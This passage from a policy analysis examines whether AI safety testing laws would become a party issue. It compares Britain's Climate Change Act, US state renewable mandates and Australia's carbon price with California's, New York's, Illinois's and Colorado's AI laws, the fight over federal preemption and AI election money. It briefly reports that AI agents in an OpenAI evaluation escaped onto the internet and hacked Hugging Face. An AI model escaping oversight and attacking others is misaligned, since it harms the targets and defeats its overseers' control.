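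In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net zero target, called this a "catastrophic mistake", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*. The party's energy spokeswoman, Claire Coutinho, compared the Act to the central planning of the 1970s. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of her government's "unwavering commitment" to the same targets.

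The vote on the next carbon budget showed how much the Conservative Party had changed. In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs had voted for the Act. On 24 June 2026, none voted for the seventh carbon budget and 85 voted against it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). It passed by 329 votes to 93 because Labour and most of the smaller parties supported it. The previous budget, in 2021, had gone through a committee without a full Commons debate, as Smeeton points out in *Analysis*. The House of Lords also voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the new budget, but this did not block it.

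The Act was still in force in late 2026. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, had planned to propose its repeal in the Commons on 2 September, but his party dropped the plan the night before, according to the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*. Heylings noted that the reason might be procedural, because Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary and the procedure he planned to use is for backbenchers. Holder (2026), in *Conservative Party reshuffle*, expected Bowie to lead the campaign against the Act in his new job.

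Repeal therefore depends on the next general election, which is due by August 2029. A British government with a majority in the Commons faces no filibuster, so the Act is easier to repeal than a comparable American statute. The Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept the 2050 target while allowing drilling at a new gas field, according to The Week's *Are Burnham’s climate credentials up to scratch?*.

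Two things had changed since 2008, the first being the Conservatives' main competition. Cameron had been trying to win over voters who cared about the environment, whereas Badenoch was losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that promised to abandon net zero. At least four of the six Reform MPs who voted against the seventh carbon budget had once been Conservatives.

The other change was that households would have to act. Much of the early progress came from power stations, and few households had to change anything. The seventh budget requires an 87% cut by 2040. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the committee expects households to replace boilers with heat pumps, switch to electric cars and eat less meat and dairy. High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made any climate policy easier to attack, so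 the tightening budgets were not the only cause of the partisan conflict.

### State renewable energy mandates

American states offer clearer evidence of organised opponents changing a party's position. About 30 states have required electricity companies to get a rising share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. Leah Stokes examined the conflicts over clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020).

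In 2008 Ohio's legislature, where Republicans controlled both chambers, voted almost unanimously to require utilities to get 12.5% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. In 2014 Republican legislators froze the requirement for two years. The Republican governor, John Kasich, signed the freeze but vetoed an attempt to extend it in 2016. In 2019, under a new governor, the legislature cut the target to 8.5% in a law that also subsidised nuclear and coal plants. Federal prosecutors later established that the utility FirstEnergy had channelled about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder, to get that law passed. In 2023 a judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison.

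Kansas adopted its renewable energy mandate in 2009 as part of a deal that allowed a new coal plant. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group backed by the owners of Koch Industries, campaigned for repeal, and conservative groups helped to defeat moderate Republican state senators in the 2012 primaries. Several repeal bills still failed. The legislature made the mandate voluntary in 2015, after wind companies accepted the change in return for avoiding a new tax. Utilities had largely met the target by then, so the wind companies no longer needed the mandate.

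Stokes argues that opponents of renewable mandates tried to influence the Republican Party as well as individual bills. They gave money to its candidates, threatened legislators with primary challenges and supplied draft bills. In 2012 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together companies and mostly Republican state legislators, published a model bill to repeal the mandates. A Republican who had voted for a mandate in 2008 could therefore face a well-funded primary challenger for defending it in 2013.

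In Texas, Governor George W. Bush signed a renewable energy mandate in 1999, and wind companies met the state's 2025 target about 15 years early. Wind farms brought rent and tax revenue to rural Republican districts. The legislature voted in 2023 to phase out the mandate, which by then had not forced any new construction for years. An industry can lose interest in defending a rule once it no longer needs it, as AI auditing firms might if customers began to demand audits without a law.

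Stokes chose states where the conflict was intense, so we can't use her cases to estimate how often mandates provoke it. Most states kept their mandates, and many states run by Democrats made them stricter. The strictness of the rules therefore came to depend more on which party ran the state, which is also a kind of party division. If Leading the Future, which has so far funded candidates from both parties, began trying to defeat supporters of testing in one party's primaries, that would be an early sign that AI was following the same course.

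### Australia's carbon price

Australia's carbon price was a party issue before it became law. Both main parties had promised an emissions trading scheme at the 2007 election. In December 2009, however, Liberal members of parliament replaced their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, who supported the Labor government's scheme, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. Abbott won by 42 votes to 41, so one more vote for Turnbull could have left both parties supporting the scheme.

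Before the 2010 election, Labor's Julia Gillard promised that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. She lost her majority and needed the Greens, who wanted a price on carbon, to stay in office. The House of Representatives passed one by 74 votes to 72 in October 2011. From July 2012, several hundred of the largest emitters paid A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas. Abbott called the carbon price a broken promise and made repeal central to his campaign. He won the 2013 election, and parliament abolished the carbon price in July 2014.

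Labor had used more than half the revenue to compensate households through tax cuts and higher benefits. Abbott promised to abolish the carbon price but keep most of the compensation, so voters could support repeal without giving up the money. Two years was also too short for companies to make many investments that depended on the price, so the law lacked both of the usual sources of lock-in.

The dispute continued after the repeal. A Liberal-led government introduced emissions limits for large industrial sites in 2016, and Labor tightened them in 2023. In November 2025, the Liberals abandoned the goal of net zero by 2050.

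### Seven laws compared

The table lists these laws with the three from the previous section. Ohio is the example for the state mandates, and the Clean Air Act's dates start in 1970.

| Law | Vote at passage | Who bears the cost | Do obligations tighten? | Industry unity | Party conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety, 1966 | 76–0 and 371–0 | Carmakers and car buyers | Yes, for new cars | United against at first, then split over airbags | Faded after about 25 years |
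| US drug approval, 1962 | Unanimous | Drug companies, and patients who wait | Little change in the basic test | Resisted at first, then mostly accepted it | Low throughout, apart from a few drugs |
| British embryo research, 1990 | 364–193 against a ban, on a free vote | A small number of researchers | No | United in favour | Low throughout |
| US Clean Air Act, 1970 | 73–0 and 374–1 | Heavy industry, coal regions, drivers | Yes, and they spread to new pollutants | Split | Rose after about 25 years |
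| British Climate Change Act, 2008 | Three votes against | Power companies, then households | Yes, with every budget | Split | Rose after about 17 years |
| Ohio renewable mandate, 2008 | Almost unanimous | Utilities and their customers | Yes, every year | Split between utilities and renewable firms | Rose after about 6 years |
| Australian carbon price, 2011 | 74–72 in the lower house | Large emitters and energy users | Yes | Split, with mining firms opposed | High from the start, repealed within 3 years |

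The vote at passage is a poor guide to whether a law later became a party issue. Five of the seven laws passed with almost no opposition, and three of those five became party issues. A near-unanimous vote may delay the conflict, as the contrast with the Australian case suggests, but the delay in Ohio was only six years. Industry unity isn't much of a guide either, because companies were split in all four contested cases and eventually in vehicle safety too.

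The outcomes fit better with whether a law's requirements tightened over time. The requirements of all four contested laws grew, while the basic tests for drugs and embryos barely changed. Vehicle safety is the exception. New cars had to meet a growing number of standards, but the dispute faded, perhaps because carmakers could add the cost to the price and advertise the improved safety. An AI testing law would probably tighten as models became more capable, which would make it more like the contested laws.

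Opposition also seems to depend on how much a law hurts the industry's main business. Carmakers and drug companies could obey every safety rule and keep selling their products. A coal company can comply with a deep cut in carbon emissions only by selling much less coal or finding a way to capture the carbon. By this reasoning, a law that lets developers release any model that passes its tests should provoke less lasting opposition than a pause or a ban on superintelligence. The difference would shrink if the tests began to block the most profitable models.

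With so few laws, these patterns could be coincidences. If five yes-or-no features had nothing to do with party conflict and each was as random as a coin toss, the chance that at least one would perfectly separate the three calm laws from the four contested ones would be about 8%. But the four contested laws belong largely to one long argument about fossil fuels. Counting them as a single case leaves only four cases and raises that chance to 49%. The point about an industry's main business is weaker still, because such a distinction is easy to find once the outcomes are known.

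The period could explain the outcomes just as well. All three of the calmer disputes had largely settled by the early 1990s, and American parties have moved apart on most subjects since then. A federal AI testing law would pass in 2027 at the earliest, and the table contains no law from such a divided period that later became less partisan.

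## AI laws already passed: what happened to the dispute afterwards

American states have passed AI laws throughout this more divided period. The oldest date from 2019, and few of the strict ones had taken effect by December 2026, but these laws are still the most direct evidence of what the parties do after an AI rule becomes law.

### The first state laws

For *How new issues become polarized*, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators at the end of 2021, and 129 from 44 states replied. Of the Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Another 53% of the Republicans wanted looser government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. The parties seemed closer on making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Overall, 45% of the legislators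 supported this, with no statistically significant difference between the parties.

That agreement is less certain than it appears, because only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part. If they all answered the question, the reported p-value of 0.20 corresponds to a gap of about 12 points, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

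The study also covers four cases of AI lawmaking. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill went through its House committee without debate or witnesses, then passed with support from both parties. In 2021 the legislature added a reporting duty. Employers that relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to tell the state the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires. One Republican defended the bill as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

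The researchers suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties backed the same rule for incompatible reasons. Republicans may have accepted the notice rule because it cost employers little and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring. Democrats may have seen it as the most they could get, or as a first step towards something stronger. If so, the 2019 law neither created nor resolved the later disagreement.

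However, the 2021 bill also changed the subject from privacy to race, on which the parties already disagreed. The other cases suggest that the subject mattered at least as much as the strictness of the rule. Idaho's legislature unanimously approved a law on algorithms that help judges decide bail, after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias. Colorado passed a 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote. A year later, some of the same Republicans supported a much stronger law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. The research covered only bills that passed, so it could have missed others that party conflict killed.

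### California's SB 53

The laws aimed at catastrophic risk came later, and the fight over California's was mostly among Democrats. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom dismissing the concerns behind it as "hypothetical" (Mission Local, 2026). Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Democrats had large enough majorities in both chambers of the state legislature to pass it without Republican votes.

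SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law doesn't require any particular test.

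Late amendments weakened the bill further. The California Legislature's list of them includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a narrower definition of some reportable incidents, which now had to cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal evaluations had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

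California's leaders then moved to add rules. In September Newsom signed two bills on independent auditors, one written by Bauer-Kahan, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, the laws regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require developers to have one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered a review of ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, including placing outside verifiers inside AI companies.

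OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the hack they called for a stronger SB 53. The hack is a better explanation for this change than the seven months OpenAI had spent under SB 53. The company was facing an investigation by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and had good reason to look cooperative. Its change of position is therefore weak evidence that the law calmed the dispute.

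Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) called the tests "unsafe experiments" whose costs the public should not have to bear. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major lab has found. A narrow safety statute evidently doesn't stop officials from suing companies under older, broader laws, but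 this dispute is between a Democrat and a company and has not divided the state's parties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, were Democrats, as was their main opponent, Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate that ended when legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut.

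Hochul signed the Act on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it the following year. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law, and that the attorney general can also enforce parts of it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California, but the final text omits outside audits, as MultiState notes. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls it "narrower and less punitive" than the June version. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

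The amendments passed the state Senate 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Democrats held no more than 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for the amendments. The partisan conflict came from outside the state. Eight days before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Hochul had just spent months weakening the bill, but she still used it against Trump when she announced her signature, writing that "the federal government doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

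Illinois went further with even less opposition. Its law passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk (2026). Given the Democratic majorities' size, at least 32 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Like its predecessors, the law makes large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

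In 2021, a simple reporting duty had split the same legislature. Two differences probably explain why the 2026 audit requirement did not. The 2021 rule covered ordinary employers, while the 2026 law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a Republican could vote for it without imposing paperwork on small businesses in the district. The earlier rule also concerned race, while the 2026 law concerns mass casualties, a danger that neither party had adopted as its issue.

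The law is also weaker than the word "audit" suggests. Auditors check whether a company has followed its own published framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). No official decides which tests are adequate or whether a model is safe to release. If legislators later try to give an official that power, the 110 votes may prove to be another pseudo-consensus. Companies also had little to resist in 2026, because the audit and framework duties don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

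Some conservatives outside these states have accepted the basic approach. In October the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology. But Democrats ran all three states that passed frontier laws. Republicans in Democratic-run states may vote for such laws while Republican-run states decline to pass them, and roll calls from the three states would not show that division.

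### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Users would also have had to assess their systems every year, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

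Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Almost immediately, Polis joined the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, all Democrats, in signing a letter that promised to revise it because technology companies had objected. Negotiations between businesses and consumer groups then failed in two legislative sessions, according to the Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, as Government Technology also reported.

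The dispute became partisan only when the federal government joined it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes a senior official accusing the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The intervention appears to have been the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). California's SB 53 had been in force for more than three months by then, so the administration seems to have preferred a target that fitted an existing party dispute, as one would expect from the early state cases.

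On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the Act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Two weeks later the legislature voted to replace it. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Companies must instead tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them and give them a chance to appeal. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, so at least 14 House Republicans and 11 of the 12 Senate Republicans supported it. Their votes help test the power of party cues, because the new law still regulates companies and the administration had just attacked the original Act as left-wing.

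A technology trade group and a coalition of unions and consumer advocates both welcomed the compromise. The dispute in Colorado therefore subsided, but only after legislators had removed the duties that businesses disliked most. Because companies never had to comply with those duties, Colorado is poor evidence that companies stop fighting a law once they have to comply with it. The dispute may also resume soon. The attorney general must write detailed rules by January 2027, and xAI had 28 days after the repeal to extend its lawsuit to the new law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). One Democratic representative who voted for the bill promised to force another debate because he thought it far too weak.

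### The attempt to override state laws

While the states were legislating, opponents of their laws turned to Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules into a budget bill, which passed by one vote. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) still cited that vote as an obstacle to preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, did much to defeat the ban, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had promoted the ban, voted to remove it once his side had lost.

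Supporters tried again that November through the annual defence bill. A group of 36 attorneys general, including Republicans from Idaho, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, wrote to Congress in protest. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* lists the danger that chatbots pose to children among their reasons. The second attempt also failed.

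Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Democrats and some of Trump's own movement opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state laws, and House Republican leaders endorsed the request.

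Preemption divides Republicans because many of them govern states with AI laws. Texas passed one with bipartisan support. It requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. A law professor told the Associated Press that a federal statute along the lines Trump wants could invalidate parts of it. Anyone who wants to keep such a law has a reason to oppose the president that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

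The state laws helped create the fight over federal preemption. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified preemption by citing a "growing patchwork" of state rules, and large technology companies lobbied for a single national standard, much as AT&T had over net neutrality. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar that lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think they have set a national standard in practice. According to Dougherty (2026), state legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid them.

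State laws may also make a federal testing law harder to pass. Each new state law gives companies another reason to demand preemption and gives state officials something to defend. By November 2026 members of Congress had made some concessions to the states, and a revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws. That could satisfy Bonta and Pritzker, but the companies would lose much of what they hoped to gain.

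### Money for and against the laws

Leading the Future, the industry's main network of super PACs, began work in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favoured regulation. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI laws, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

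This looks like the countermobilisation that Patashnik and Pierson describe, but the order of events only partly fits. When Leading the Future launched, none of the three frontier laws had been enacted. Colorado had passed its Act, New York's bill was waiting for the governor's signature, and Congress had just refused to preempt the states. The donors were probably reacting to the prospect of many more laws as well as to the one already passed.

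The network's first major target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's bill and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after the network contributed $8 million towards defeating him and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Two other legislators who had worked on state AI laws, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's Act, won House seats that November with help from Public First.

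The attack on Bores also shows that countermobilisation can provoke a backlash, in this case among the industry's own employees and donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already given the network $25 million, but he dropped a plan to give the same again after many of the company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's funders, said he would not donate again.

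Most of the conflict took place within the parties. The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS describes. Leading the Future could claim that 41 of its 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but it had backed many people in safe seats. Its money also didn't reliably buy agreement. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

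Donors' other gifts followed party lines more closely. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the source of these figures, describes Democrats winning in several states by campaigning against technology billionaires and data centres. A voter who ignored the arguments over SB 53 could still have got the impression that year that AI money went to Republicans and that Democrats opposed it. If that impression lasts, it could divide the parties over testing more than anything in the state laws.

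### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a mandatory testing law now in force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce any serious risks they find. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act's bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, began in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due in August 2026.

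As that date approached, the heads of more than 40 European firms called in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Parliament backed a postponement in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. In May its negotiators agreed with the member states to move most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

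A slightly larger majority voted to delay part of the Act than had voted to pass it. Europe's mainstream parties supported both decisions, so the delay is not a sign of growing party conflict, but it does show that a broad coalition can loosen a law as easily as it passed one. The testing duties for general-purpose models kept their original date, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers under them in August 2026. These duties probably escaped the delay partly because they fall on a few large companies, most of them American, while the delayed high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses.

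South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with support from 260 of the 264 members who voted or abstained. It did so during a political crisis that made broad agreement unlikely. The Assembly had already impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after the vote. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of AI in sensitive fields such as health care, and assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

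The opposition then won the presidency in June 2025, and the new government put the law into effect on schedule in January 2026, promising not to impose fines for at least a year. Start-ups had complained that the rules were vague, while civil society groups had complained that they were too weak. South Korea is a rare case of a binding AI law that passed during a bitter party conflict and survived a change of ruling party. The law may have stayed out of that conflict because it required so little. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and much of the Act promotes the industry.

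### Timing, scope and preemption

The table brings the six laws together. Vote totals are for the versions named.

| Law | Strongest duty | Vote | What changed after passage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Carried by large Democratic majorities | Separate laws on auditors, and a review of how to strengthen it | In force since January 2026 |
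| New York RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | 58–1 in the Senate (2026 amendments) | Rewritten three months after signing | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Annual independent audit | 110–0 and 52–5 | Nothing yet | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Take care to prevent discrimination | 57–6 and 34–1 (2026 replacement) | Delayed, blocked by a court, then replaced | Never took effect, replacement starts January 2027 |
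| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models | 523–46 | High-risk rules delayed until December 2027 or later | Partly in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of powerful models | 260 of 264 | Grace period on fines | In force since January 2026 |

Opponents usually asked legislators to delay these laws, narrow their definitions or lower their penalties, and rarely to repeal them. Politicians who had supported the laws often granted these changes. A delay saves companies money immediately, and a legislator can vote for one without admitting that the original vote was a mistake. It also prolongs the dispute, because a company that has won one delay has reason to ask for another.

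Party conflict within US states was mostly low when the laws passed and has stayed low. At the federal level it grew, as the Trump administration attacked state laws and Democrats such as Hochul used them against the president. But the federal divide is not strictly partisan. After the November election, two Democrats and a Republican started a House caucus on AI safety, which more than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. States largely stopped arguing about whether to have a frontier law, and people who had lost that argument began arguing about whether states should be allowed to have one.

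The calm inside the states is weak evidence that binding laws reduce partisan conflict. SB 53 was the only one of the four American laws that any company had to obey in 2026, and it had been in force for only eleven months. Ohio's renewable energy mandate and Britain's Climate Change Act would have looked just as secure after eleven months. None of the American laws lets an official stop a release, so they provide no evidence of how a party would respond if a regulator held back a popular model.

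The Hugging Face hack, the warnings from AI companies' employees and a midterm election all came within five months, and each could have changed the politics of AI even if no state had passed an AI law. It is therefore uncertain whether the earlier laws led to what followed. This is clearest for OpenAI's change of position on SB 53, but it also applies to the new laws on auditors and the elections of Wiener and Rutinel.

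This record contains almost nothing about voters. The roll calls show what legislators did, and no pollster appears to have asked the same question about a state's AI law before and after it took effect. A pollster still could, because the laws in New York, Illinois and Colorado all start on 1 January 2027. The pollster could survey people there and in neighbouring states such as Pennsylvania, Indiana and Utah in December 2026, then survey the same people a year later. National news would reach both groups, so a difference in how their partisan gaps changed would be some evidence of the laws' effect. The most likely result is no difference, since few voters will know that their state has such a law.

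## How fast-changing AI policy weakens the comparison

Evidence from older issues is less useful for AI if the politics of AI moves much faster. Carmakers took about two decades to accept airbags, and Britain's Conservatives took 17 years to turn against the Climate Change Act, but the Trump administration changed its mind about testing AI models twice in two weeks. The older evidence is also less useful if an AI law goes out of date before people get used to it.

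### How quickly positions have changed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was holding back a model called Mythos because it could find and exploit software security flaws. Officials drafted an order asking companies to let the government test new models for 90 days before release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, Trump pulled the order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, citing competition with China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

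Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the review to 30 days. The review was still voluntary, but Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described the order as a change of course for a White House that had tried to minimise regulation. By 19 June the government had also ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after its launch. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government cited national security but showed almost none of its evidence, and that Anthropic disputed the danger. In September Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, then signed an accord that promised outside safety auditors.

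A statute would be harder to reverse. But these changes in AI policy still matter for party cues, because a Republican who followed Trump on every point would have changed position several times since January 2025.

Congressional interest in AI also changes faster than Congress can legislate. In mid-September, some members seemed to treat AI as more urgent within a week of the warnings from AI companies' leaders and employees, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. But most of them were about to leave Washington until after the election.

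The processes behind the old delays run at different speeds, so we can't forecast the delays for AI by dividing them all by the same factor. Laurin found people rationalising new restrictions within days, so they would have time to do that even if the law changed every year. Lock-in takes longer because companies must spend money on complying with a particular set of rules, and they will spend less if they expect the rules to change soon. Faster progress in AI also doesn't bring elections forward. We may therefore learn more about AI from the short experiments than from the long histories, although only the histories cover politicians and companies.

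### A threshold that ages in two directions

Suppose a law passed in the spring of 2027 covers every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's order used this number for its reporting duty, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses serious risks. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, defends such limits on the ground that the amount of computing used in training is a good indicator of a model's abilities and risks. The paper also says this amount is increasing quickly, which is a problem for a fixed limit.

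Computing for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. If computing grows by a factor of g each year, a developer using 1/k as much as the leader reaches the threshold log(k)/log(g) years later. With fivefold growth, the lag is about 17 months for a developer using a tenth as much and 34 months for one using a hundredth. Across Epoch's 90% confidence interval for growth, fourfold to sixfold, the first lag ranges from about 15 to 20 months.

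xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26. If smaller developers' computing grows as fast as the leader's, a developer with a tenth of xAI's computing would have crossed that threshold in July 2026, and one with a hundredth would cross it in December 2027. If the law's duties began 18 months after passage, both developers would already be above the threshold by then.

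Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would put the number near 100 in the autumn of 2028, when the duties began. The projection for 2030 ranges from 61 to 528, and one developer can account for several models. Still, a law that Congress wrote for a handful of rich companies would eventually cover many smaller ones without another vote. Illinois Republicans could support an audit law partly because it spared small businesses, and a threshold based only on computing would gradually remove that reason.

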